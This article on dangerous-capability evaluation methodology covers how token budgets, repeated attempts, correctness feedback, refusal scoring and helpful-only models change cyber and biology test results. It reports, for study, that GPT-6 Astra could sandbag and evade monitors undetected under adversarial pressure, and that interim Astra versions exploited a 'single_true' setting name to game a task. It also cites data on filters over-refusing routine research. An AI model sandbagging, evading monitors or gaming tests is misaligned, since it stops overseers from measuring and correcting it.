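By this method, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws (44%). On a typical one of those 18, two of the three attempts succeeded, so the success rate per attempt across all 41 flaws was probably about 29%. In a second set of runs, the scaffold sent the model reminders, such as to submit its work or keep going, and the model succeeded on 16 flaws. Anthropic reports a combined total of 21, which reflects up to six attempts per flaw and two different setups.

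OpenAI's older pass@12 tests allowed far more retries. Given 12 attempts, o3 solved 89% of high-school-level capture-the-flag challenges, 68% of college-level ones and 59% of professional-level ones. On a simulated network, OpenAI used pass@12 when o3 worked alone or with hints, but pass@1 when o3 was given part of the solution code. Comparisons across those conditions therefore have to account for the change in scoring as well as the extra help.

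### How many attempts to run

The rarer the success a tester needs to detect, the more attempts the test needs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the tester needs 14 attempts if the model succeeds 20% of the time, 29 if it succeeds 10% and 59 if it succeeds 5%. Ten failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%.

Some common statistical methods understate the uncertainty that comes from having few attempts. For its o3 system card, OpenAI calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from the recorded attempts. If all 16 attempts at a task failed, every sample would also contain only failures, and the method would treat a 0% success rate as certain. OpenAI warns that its intervals can be too narrow for this reason, especially when there are few attempts and the success rate is near 0% or 100%.

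More attempts don't make up for a small set of tasks. As an estimate of how o1 would do on similar new challenges, its pass@1 on CyBench had a standard error of 7.1 points, nearly all of it from the choice of tasks. Chance differences between attempts contributed less than 1 point, because o1 had mixed results on at most six tasks. Doubling the number of tasks would have reduced the standard error to about 5 points, while doubling the number of attempts would have barely changed it.

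A tester with limited money can start with five attempts at every task and then add more where the result is still unclear. If the purpose is to find the limit of the model's ability, tasks with no successes should get the most extra attempts. The tester should set this rule in advance. Stopping as soon as a success appears would save money but inflate the observed success rate.

### One long attempt or many short ones

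With a fixed number of tokens, a tester can run one long attempt or divide the tokens among several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options by reanalyzing their logs. The table shows the average score across six models for one attempt with the full budget and for ten attempts with a tenth of the budget each, where one success was enough. None of these benchmarks measures cyber or biology skills.

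| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 |

Splitting the budget helped most on questions the model could answer without tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts did better than a single long attempt once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, this didn't happen until the total budget reached 23 million to 30 million tokens, because a software task takes many steps and a short attempt often ends too early.

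Newer models tended to gain less from splitting one long attempt into several short ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored higher with one long attempt than with ten short ones, though the individual differences are uncertain because the benchmark had only 12 tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues left the cyber tasks out of this analysis, but their other results suggest that splitting the token budget across several attempts is risky for long attacks. No model had completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would all have failed, while a single attempt of 100 million could have succeeded.

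Capture-the-flag tasks are less clear-cut. Suppose one attempt with 50 million tokens succeeds 60% of the time. Ten attempts with 5 million tokens each would do better only if each had more than about a 9% chance of success. The tester can check whether the chance is that high in the logs of the long attempts.

The best split may also lie between the two extremes. *When Agents Slow Down* studied open-ended problems in which an agent keeps improving a solution, such as packing shapes into a small space. Because scores on different problems are not comparable, the study used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A solution with a 400-point lead has 10-to-1 odds of beating the other.

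Each tenfold increase in the number of independent attempts adds 400 Elo points. If one person takes the best of ten attempts and another has just one, each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best. The odds are therefore 10 to 1 in favor of the first person, which corresponds to 400 points. Agents working continuously often gained more than this at first, but their progress eventually fell below that rate, so starting a new attempt became a better use of further tokens.

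On one packing problem, the agent Kimi Code reached this point at about 38 million tokens. With a total of 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points (equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons) and ten short sessions by 355 (about 89%). The researchers suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and then has trouble switching, while a new session may choose a better one.

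A hacking agent can get stuck in the same way, for example by spending hours on a weakness that leads nowhere. But the study included no cyber tasks, and its method needs scores that improve gradually, whereas a flag is either captured or not. The turning point also differed between this problem and the full benchmark, so a cyber tester would have to find it for each kind of task and should not apply the 38-million figure elsewhere.

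### Correctness feedback

An agent that is told whether each answer was right can try many answers within one attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that allowing further answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points with correctness feedback and by 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 points without it. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on success rates for the other three benchmarks.

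Feedback on submissions probably helped most on Humanity's Last Exam because the model has no other way to check its answers there. When it learns that an answer is wrong, it can discard it and keep looking. It took about 13 submissions to get 90% of the total gain.

AISI collected its cyber data only with feedback, so the size of feedback's effect on hacking tasks is unknown. The effect may be small when the agent can see that it has broken in. It would be larger if the target contained several false flags, or if the agent had to guess which of many files the attacker wanted.

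Testers should give a model feedback on its attempts only if an attacker would get it too. An attacker can see whether a browser exploit runs their code, but finding out whether a laboratory protocol works means trying it, which may take weeks. On a four-choice biology question, feedback would let a model find the right answer by elimination in at most four submissions. Testers should also label scores from runs with feedback, because readers would otherwise take pass@1 to mean that the model got only one try.

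### Forecasting success over many attempts

An attacker might run a model hundreds or thousands of times, which is more than most testers can run. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* examines how to forecast pass@k for up to 1,000 attempts from one to 100 attempts per task. It checks the forecasts against results from 10,000 attempts per task.

Such a forecast depends on assumptions about how success rates vary between tasks. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that n attempts per task don't generally determine pass@k for any k larger than n, however many tasks the test contains. With one attempt per task, the tester learns only the average success rate. That average is 50% both for a model that always solves the same half of the tasks and for one that solves every task half the time, but their pass@10 scores are 50% and 99.9%.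 A second attempt per task would separate these two models, but some other models with different pass@10 scores would still look the same.

The uncertainty is greatest for tasks the model has never solved. Suppose it fails all ten attempts at each of 50 difficult hacking tasks. If its true success rate on each task were 0.1%, it would have a 61% chance of failing all 500 attempts. Its pass@1,000 would then be 63%, compared with zero if the tasks were impossible for it.

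A capture-the-flag attempt costs AISI about $10 on average, so 1,000 attempts would cost about $10,000, which some attackers could afford. Such a forecast is therefore worth making, but *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* recommends reading it alongside the full range of values that fit the recorded results. For the 50 unsolved tasks, that range would be too wide to rule out a dangerous capability, and the tester would need more attempts to narrow it.

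## Choosing settings for biology tests

Automatically graded question sets were the most common type of biology test in the model cards that Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined. They made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Larger budgets probably matter less on these tests than on cyber tests, because a model answering a question about a failed laboratory experiment usually can't check its answer, while a hacking agent can run its exploit and see whether it works. Refusals and the scoring rule can move the result by tens of points.

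### Recall and reasoning

Extra reasoning helps a model use what it knows but can't supply a fact it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on three sets of general-knowledge questions, without outside sources. For most models, accuracy did not rise consistently with more reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its higher settings, but its accuracy hardly changed.

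The exceptions were mostly models that had too few tokens to finish. Two Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on one question set when the thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget often cut their reasoning short. Raising the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

More reasoning also made some models more likely to guess. On one set of questions, 95% of the new wrong answers that OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b gave at higher effort were to questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. If a biology test lets the model say it doesn't know, the tester should count those responses separately at each effort level.

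Biology question sets mix recall with reasoning. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions cover things an outsider could learn only by tracking down paper authors or knowing people in the field, so a model either picked up the answer in training or has to guess. A troubleshooting question describes the procedure and the failed result, so the model can rule out explanations one by one. Higher reasoning effort should help more with troubleshooting, but there is little direct evidence for this.

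### Biology scores by effort level

Published biology scores at several effort levels are hard to find. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and ran its question sets only at xhigh effort. The model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the 322-question set that OpenAI also uses, but we can't tell from this whether it would have scored as well at medium effort. SecureBio's public dashboard doesn't compare effort levels either, because SecureBio uses identical configurations to keep models comparable.

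The text of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card gives one raw score for each question set. A note under the virology chart explains how OpenAI estimated API costs, which suggests that the company also looked at how the score changes with spending.

The closest comparison is from World Class Biology, SecureBio's set of 96 open-ended questions on rare expert knowledge, though the test was not designed to isolate the effect of extra computing. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 56.2%. SecureBio gives a margin of 3.8 points for the Pro score, so the 7-point gap could be partly due to chance. Both models also refused about 16% of the questions.

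Two of the non-cyber benchmarks in AISI's study of inference compute offer indirect evidence, though neither is a weapons test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model leveled off before 64,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added an average of 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether its answers were right, and 8.3 points when it did not. The 8.3-point gain is the better guide for biology questions, because a real user would have no answer key.

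These results don't justify assuming that effort makes no difference in biology, and a sweep of effort levels is affordable. Running 322 questions ten times at each of five effort levels takes 16,100 calls. At an average of 10,000 tokens per call, that is 161 million tokens, about as many as three full-length attempts at one of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. The sweep would cost more than those attempts because most of its tokens would be output, which is more expensive than the input that makes up most of a hacking run.

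The tester can also vary the prompt. For virology questions, Meta prompted the model to list several non-obvious observations about the problem, derive more from those, and only then work toward an answer.

### Scoring the answers

The simplest rule gives credit for choosing the one right option. OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test works this way, with 60 questions and four options each.

VCT gives credit only for the full set of correct statements, which makes small improvements look larger. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would get full credit on 66% of questions with four statements and 35% of those with ten. If higher effort raised its accuracy per statement by 5 points, to 95%, those scores would rise by about 15 and 25 points, to 81% and 60%.

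The version of the test matters too. Some developers leave out the VCT questions that include images. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the text questions and warns that its results don't apply to the full test.

Open-ended questions remove the answer options. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a set about errors in laboratory protocols, as short-answer questions to make them harder and more realistic. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) made similar changes across a broad set of biology research tasks and also required models to find some of the information themselves. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model.

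Long answers usually need a rubric, and the tester then has to choose between partial credit and a pass mark. In Liu, Ho and colleagues' *LifeSciBench*, a set of 750 life-science tasks, OpenAI's specialized model GPT-Rosalind earned 57.6% of the available points on average but passed only 36.1% of the tasks, because a pass required 70% of the points. *LifeSciBench* tests ordinary research, but a biological risk test with a rubric would involve the same choice.

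Some of OpenAI's older model cards used consensus@32 for multiple-choice tests, scoring the most common of 32 answers. If a model picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong ones 20% of the time, the vote is right about 85% of the time. So a consensus@32 score is not comparable with the average score of single answers, even on the same questions.

Voting can't fix a mistake that the model makes consistently. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried consensus scoring on gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. Adding votes did not improve scores on the tacit-knowledge test or on a troubleshooting test, and they concluded that consensus scoring was not an effective way to elicit the model's ability.

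Human baselines can also be based on a vote. The 80% threshold for the tacit-knowledge test is the score of the experts' most common answers, which is probably higher than a typical expert would get alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the 54% threshold for ProtocolQA as the consensus expert baseline, but OpenAI's Astra card describes the same threshold as the performance of an expert at the 80th percentile.

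### Refusals

A model that declines a question earns no credit for it, even if it knows the answer. OpenAI therefore publishes a second score that counts refusals and "safe completions" (replies that leave out the dangerous part) as successes. SecureBio instead excludes refused questions and calculates the percentage correct among the rest.

The table applies both methods to GPT-6 Astra. The figures that exclude refusals are estimates based on OpenAI's two published scores, assuming that no refused question had already earned credit.

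| Test | Raw score | Refusals excluded | Refusals counted as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The refusal adjustment changes the outcome only on the tacit-knowledge test, where Astra scores 63% without it and 90% with it, against a threshold of 80%. The 27-point difference corresponds to 16 of the 60 questions. In OpenAI's March 2026 card, three earlier models also passed the threshold only when refusals counted as successes.

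SecureBio measured 57.8% for Astra on VCT, about 2 points below the estimate in the table. The scoring method therefore explains only part of the gap between that result and OpenAI's 63.1%. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of the model, and the two organizations may also have used different settings or definitions of a refusal.

Both methods give misleading scores when a model refuses most of a test. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens. OpenAI's method would score it above 90% even if all its answers were wrong. SecureBio's method scored it higher than GPT-5.5, but Claude Opus 4's score was based on less than a tenth of the questions. SecureBio marks such results on its charts so that readers don't take them at face value.

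Refusals can also hide the effect of a setting. In this invented example, a model is given the same 100 questions at two effort levels and refuses more often when it reasons longer.

| | Medium effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55 | 50 |
| Wrong | 35 | 20 |
| Refused | 10 | 30 |
| Raw score | 55% | 50% |
| OpenAI's method | 65% | 80% |
| SecureBio's method | 61% | 71% |

The raw score falls by 5 points, while OpenAI's method shows a gain of 15 and SecureBio's a gain of 10. If a helpful-only version of the model could have answered 5 of the 10 refused questions at medium effort and 12 of the 30 at max, its scores would be 60% and 62%, and the real effect of effort would be 2 points. OpenAI's method overstates the gain because it counts every refusal as a correct answer. SecureBio's method overstates it because the refused questions were harder than the others.

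Longer reasoning may change how often a model refuses. *Evaluating calibrated refusal* (2026), a study of biology agents, found that models with room to reason showed some potential to identify more real threats. But most refusals in that study came from the provider's filter, which blocks a request before the agent starts to reason. LatchBio's summary of the results, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, reports that the filter stopped GPT-5.5 on 40% of routine research tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. Raising the effort level can't affect a request that never reaches the model, so the tester should ask the developer to turn the filter off. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the filter off and saw no refusals on VCT, so no adjustment was needed.

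Refusals can distort comparisons between developers even more. *RefusalBench* sent identical biology prompts to 19 models in May 2026, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

A refusal may also contain part of the answer. In SecureBio's agentic tests, GPT-5.5 often said it couldn't help and then described an alternative that met many of the original requirements. On one planning task, every run included a refusal, yet the model still earned points. SecureBio's corrected score excludes such runs, which discards ability that the model showed. The tester should read a sample of refusals before deciding how to treat them.

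### When to use a helpful-only model

A helpful-only model is the better choice when the raw and refusal-adjusted scores fall on opposite sides of a threshold, as they did on Astra's tacit-knowledge test, or when refusal rates differ between the settings or models being compared. If the ordinary model refuses almost nothing, testing a helpful-only version as well adds cost and little information.

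The additional training can change more than refusals, so the helpful-only version doesn't always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. On a test of which viruses can enter which cells, ordinary Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45. OpenAI reports the higher of the two scores on the protein test. Running both versions guards against choosing the weaker one.

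Outside testers usually depend on the developer for access to a helpful-only model, but anyone with enough skill and computing power can train one from an open-weight model. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss to estimate what a determined attacker could do with it after release. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its score on a general science test.

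Besides changing settings, they trained the model to search the web while it reasoned and gave it biology data, including protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. They used the highest effort level throughout and assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing.

Scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused, and the retrained model beat the expert baseline. The retrained model still fell short of experts at debugging protocols, despite training aimed at that skill. It was one point better than o3 on tacit knowledge and worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. The same run included both web search training and biology data, so the final scores don't show how much each contributed.

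### Tools and agentic tasks

The limits on recall don't apply when a model can look things up. Laurent and colleagues found that web search and code execution helped models most with finding information in papers, patents and clinical trials, and with working on DNA sequences. Specialized databases remained difficult even with tools. A low limit on tool use could hide some of these gains. In its runs of the older LAB-Bench, Meta allowed at most five tool calls per question, then asked the model for a final answer.

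Agentic biology tasks resemble cyber tests more than question sets, because the agent can often check its work. In OpenAI's viral shell task, for example, an agent could set aside 1,000 of the 5,000 measured variants, predict them from the other 4,000 and revise its method if the predictions were poor. More tokens allow more rounds of testing and revision.

The table shows OpenAI's four current tests of biological prediction, which stand in for more dangerous design work. OpenAI describes most of the thresholds as preliminary and based them partly on expert judgment.

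| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, helpful-only | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral shell assembly | 0.529 | 0.528 | — | 0.600 |
| Effects of protein mutations | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Virus entry into cells | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a bacterial virus (lower is better) | — | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra missed all four thresholds. Sol and Astra have nearly identical scores on viral shells, which could mean that the data don't allow better predictions or that both agents stopped too early. A capability curve would help show which. To produce one, the tester could have the agent save its current predictions at regular intervals, then score them after the run without showing the agent the results.

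Longer runs also give an agent more time to find flaws in the test. In a protein-binding task that OpenAI is now retiring, the agent had to identify which of five candidates would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of Astra inferred that only one would bind because the name of a setting on the test machine included "single_true".

SecureBio's tests of Astra showed progress on agentic tasks that did not appear in some of SecureBio's question sets. Astra scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%) and lower on World Class Biology (61.6% against 67.6%). But on ReproBAIT, where the agent rebuilds biological AI models from published papers, Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol on the same six tasks.

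Astra was also the first model to produce workable protein designs within the time and computing limits of SecureBio's design task. Earlier models SecureBio tested may have lacked the skill, or they may have worked too slowly to finish. Rerunning one of them with twice the time would help show which. If the original limits represent the time and computing an attacker could have, testers should keep them and report the longer run separately.

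An agent can fail a whole task because of a small technical mistake. SecureBio noticed that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology but sometimes submitted Python scripts with indentation errors. An attacker would see the error message and ask for a correction, so a test that allows only one submission could understate how much the model helps.

*OmicsBench* (2026) tested models on 97 long data-analysis tasks from ordinary biology research. Allowing retries within a run raised the score of every combination of model and scaffold by 0.09 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best combination, which used Claude Opus 5, went from 0.57 to 0.67. Separate runs of the same task varied little, so starting over in a new run would probably have helped less.

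## Deciding which result to report as the model's capability

In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens per attempt and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose the developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model succeeds 20% of the time (an invented threshold, since AISI gives none). The developer could report the highest score, the score in the configuration users get, the score at the same token budget as other models, or the whole capability curve. The model appears above or below the threshold depending on this choice.

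| Result reported | Score | Against the 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 30% | Above |
| Score as offered to users, if the product stops at 2 million tokens | 5% | Below |
| Score at a matched budget of 2 million tokens | 5% | Below |
| Score at a matched budget of 50 million tokens | 30% | Above |
| Capability curve | 5% rising to 30% | Crosses at about 14 million tokens |

The crossing point is calculated by assuming that every doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points, which is roughly what AISI found on its cyber tasks. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have measured about 17.5% and placed the model just below the threshold.

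### The highest score

The case for reporting the highest score is that attackers also look for the settings that work best. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for evaluating models "at the upper limit of their abilities", so that testers don't underestimate what people could use the models to do.

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) explains why a few expensive successes can matter. If a model needs a lot of computing to perform well, stealing it for large-scale use becomes less attractive, because the thief still has to pay for the computing. But a thief who wants help with only a few tasks, such as getting information needed for a biological weapon, can spend heavily on each one.

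Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI aims for its tests to approximate what the attackers it worries about could get out of a model, including with the best available scaffolds. It still treats the results as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because elicitation methods keep improving.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it can't show that the model is still below it. To conclude that the model is below the threshold, a developer needs to leave a margin for better elicitation. For example, if the threshold is 20% and the highest measured score is 17%, the model is already over the threshold if a better scaffold would add 5 points.

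A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do this without being detected. This happened under adversarial conditions and doesn't show that Astra sandbagged in its ordinary capability tests. But it means that a score measured at maximum effort with a large budget could still understate what a model can do.

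### The score that users can get

A developer deciding whether to release a product also needs to know what the product would let people do. Most users never change the effort level, and safeguards block many dangerous requests. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to bypass the model's cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A score measured with refusals removed does not reflect this difference.

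Some developers have published dangerous capability results at settings closer to ordinary use than to the maximum. Anthropic's cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview used default effort, and xAI tested Grok 4.20 as a single agent although xAI also offered a multi-agent mode.

Users don't all get the same configuration. Ord noted in 2025 that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the versions of its models that used the most inference compute. OpenAI's September results for Astra reflect what users in Daybreak Blue, its access program for defensive cybersecurity work, can get, not the default product. Evaluators who report a "deployed" score therefore have to specify which users it describes.

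Product limits may not stop an attacker either. If a product ends each session after 2 million tokens, the attacker can open another session and paste in notes from the last one. The 5% score would then understate what even an ordinary subscriber could achieve with some persistence.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organization FAR.AI, argues that developers should report results both with and without safeguards. A model might be safe only because it isn't very capable, in which case the result is little evidence of whether the same safeguards would work on a stronger model. A developer who tests only with safeguards on also can't tell how much harm could follow if they fail.

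### The score at a matched budget

Matched budgets are best for comparing models. If one model gets 2 million tokens and another gets 50 million, a reader can't tell how much of the difference in their scores comes from the models. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend using the same rules and budgets to track progress. Limiting the budget can also help, according to METR, because the best models may all score near 100% with a large budget, while a smaller one can still show differences between them.

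The main objection is that the budget can determine which model looks more dangerous. Suppose an older model scores 12% with 2 million tokens and 18% with 50 million, while the newer model, from AISI's example, scores 5% and 30%. The older model leads by 7 points at the smaller budget but trails by 12 at the larger one, where only the newer model crosses the threshold.

To avoid this problem, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over a wide range of budgets. They also point out that testing models under identical conditions doesn't guarantee full elicitation. A scaffold that suits one model may limit another's performance, so even a fair comparison can underestimate both.

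Average scores can also hide differences on individual tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. An older model could therefore be the better choice for a particular attack even if its average score is lower at every budget.

### The whole capability curve

AISI argues that evaluators should report capability curves, especially when scores may still be rising at the largest budget. In its March study of cyber tests, AISI wrote that policymakers and developers need "accurate capability ceiling estimates, not point estimates at fixed budgets". In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the ICML machine learning conference, the researcher Noam Brown makes a similar case and proposes updating preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

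A curve lets readers with different concerns use the same test. McFadyen and colleagues note that the high end indicates what well-resourced attackers could achieve, and the low end what people with less money could achieve. OpenAI's curves for GPT-5.6 serve a related purpose but plot scores across effort levels.

But to decide from a curve whether the model needs stronger safeguards, someone has to choose the budget at which the threshold applies, and a developer could choose one that gives the answer it wants. The curve also depends on the scaffold, the tools and how the agent divides its budget among attempts.

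A developer can make the curve easier to use by reporting the smallest budget at which the model reaches the threshold, which is about 14 million tokens in the example. METR includes this among its measures of ability, as the expenditure needed for a fixed score. If the model never reaches the 20% threshold, the developer can report that it stayed below it up to the largest budget tested.

In May 2026, Tommaso Cerruti's *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* went further and argued that risk assessments should consider budgets an economically rational attacker would pay for. Such an attacker might generate many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve an attack, and put more compute into the attempts that look promising. Cerruti also called for safety claims to specify the conditions under which they hold.

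Projecting to these budgets can reveal a risk that the tester couldn't afford to measure, but forecasts from cheaper runs can be far too high or too low. A projected score is therefore a good reason to run more tests or add safeguards, but weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Ruling out an ability and describing a product

The right result to report depends on the conclusion the developer wants to draw. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, recommends that developers state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability.

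Ruling a capability in takes less evidence than ruling it out. If the model reaches 20% under any conditions that a realistic attacker could reproduce, it has crossed the threshold, and a low score at a smaller budget doesn't change that. The developer can then stop increasing the budget, unless it wants to know how far above the threshold the model is.

To rule out a capability, the developer needs to estimate the highest score the model could reach. Suppose a different model scores 12% with 50 million tokens, and its score is still rising by 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. If that continued, it would reach 20% at about 315 million tokens. AISI's average cost for an attempt limited to 50 million tokens was about $10, so the larger attempt might cost around $63. The 12% score therefore can't rule out the capability for an attacker with a few hundred dollars to spend.

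If the curve had leveled off at 12%, the case would be stronger. The developer would still have to check that the plateau was real and give a reason to think that better tools or further training wouldn't add another 8 percentage points.

To describe what an ordinary user can get from a model, a developer should test it as deployed, with safeguards on and the product's usual limits. OpenAI made this distinction when it chose the effort levels for its GPT-5.6 tests. In AISI's example, the developer should base the threshold decision on the 30% score. It can also publish the 5% score to describe a product limited to 2 million tokens, but it can't use that score to override the threshold result.

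### What frameworks and laws require

In the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers who sign the Code recognize that risk assessments should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, "the computing resources available at inference time". Signing is voluntary, but the Code gives developers of the most advanced models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers begin on August 2, 2026.

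The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the Code's appendix on elicitation as requiring "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" that minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match the capabilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use. The examples include adapting test-time compute.

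The Code calls for evidence about both the most a model can do and what it does in ordinary use. In AISI's example, a test limited to 2 million tokens would be hard to defend if likely attackers could pay for 50 million.

In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also judged models by what realistic attackers could do with them. To conclude that a model was below a capability threshold, it had to show that researchers couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model, even when they had enough resources for their results to apply to such attackers. Testers had to assume that attackers might bypass the model's safety training or steal the model. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to give models suitable scaffolding and other aids so that its tests would also cover the systems people were likely to build with those models.

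These documents all support strong elicitation, but none sets a token budget or number of attempts, and developers have made different choices. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison notes that Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pass@5 results in some biological tests. In the July edition, the institute found that one developer reported capture-the-flag results as pass@30 and another as pass@12, while several reported no tests.

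The choice of scoring rule can easily change a score by more than the gap between that score and a threshold. If a model had a 5% chance of success on each attempt at every task, its pass@12 would be 46% and its pass@30 would be 79%. A framework that sets a threshold of 20% without specifying the scoring rule leaves the tester much of the decision about whether the model crosses it.

Laws often use training compute to decide which models or developers to cover. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. California's SB 53, a transparency law, combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with a revenue threshold.

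Ord points out that a model below such a threshold might become as capable as one above it if it uses enough inference compute. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found that, on a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10^25 reached with about 111,000. Extra inference can't fully replace training, though, because its gains eventually level off.

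Regulators could rely more on capability tests with large inference budgets. Ord writes that the AI Act would allow this, because the EU's AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. SB 53 would not, because it requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks but lets them choose the test settings.

### Who could afford the larger run

In AISI's example, each attempt costs about $10 and 30% of attempts succeed, so each success would cost about $33 on average. Almost any attacker could afford that, so the developer couldn't dismiss the 30% score as something only a government could achieve.

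Small budgets can also pay for better elicitation. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* reports that less than $36 of computing was enough to improve an agent's performance on a set of capture-the-flag exercises. One method it examines is training the agent on its own successful runs.

Whether to report the result of a more expensive run depends on how much the attacker would spend. A student might not spend $10,000 on an attack, but a criminal group expecting a ransom of $1 million probably would. The developer should set the spending limit before seeing the results, based on the threat the threshold is supposed to cover.

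The cost of human labor is a useful comparison for inference costs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons inference costs rise. Models may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more for a person to do, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. A $200 attempt would be cheap for an attack that takes an expert 20 hours at $100 an hour, or $2,000 in total.

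Falling prices let more people afford larger runs. In January 2025, *Scaling inference*, an article on the forum LessWrong, put the cost of running OpenAI's o3 at its maximum setting at about $3,000 per puzzle on the ARC-AGI reasoning test. It estimated that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same run would cost $30 after two years. If prices fell threefold a year instead, reaching $30 would take a little over four years.

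METR cites research finding that the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly, while reaching the frontier keeps requiring more spending. Abilities that only a government can afford to use today may therefore become widely affordable, but the most capable systems may become more expensive to run.

### Do maximum settings overstate the risk?

A laboratory test can make an attack look easier than it would be in practice. The target may have no security staff, the tester may have disabled the safeguards, and the model may receive feedback that an attacker wouldn't get. If developers treat every such success as a real threat, they could delay useful products or impose restrictions that do little good. McCaslin and colleagues want better reporting partly because governments and outside experts need evidence to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough.

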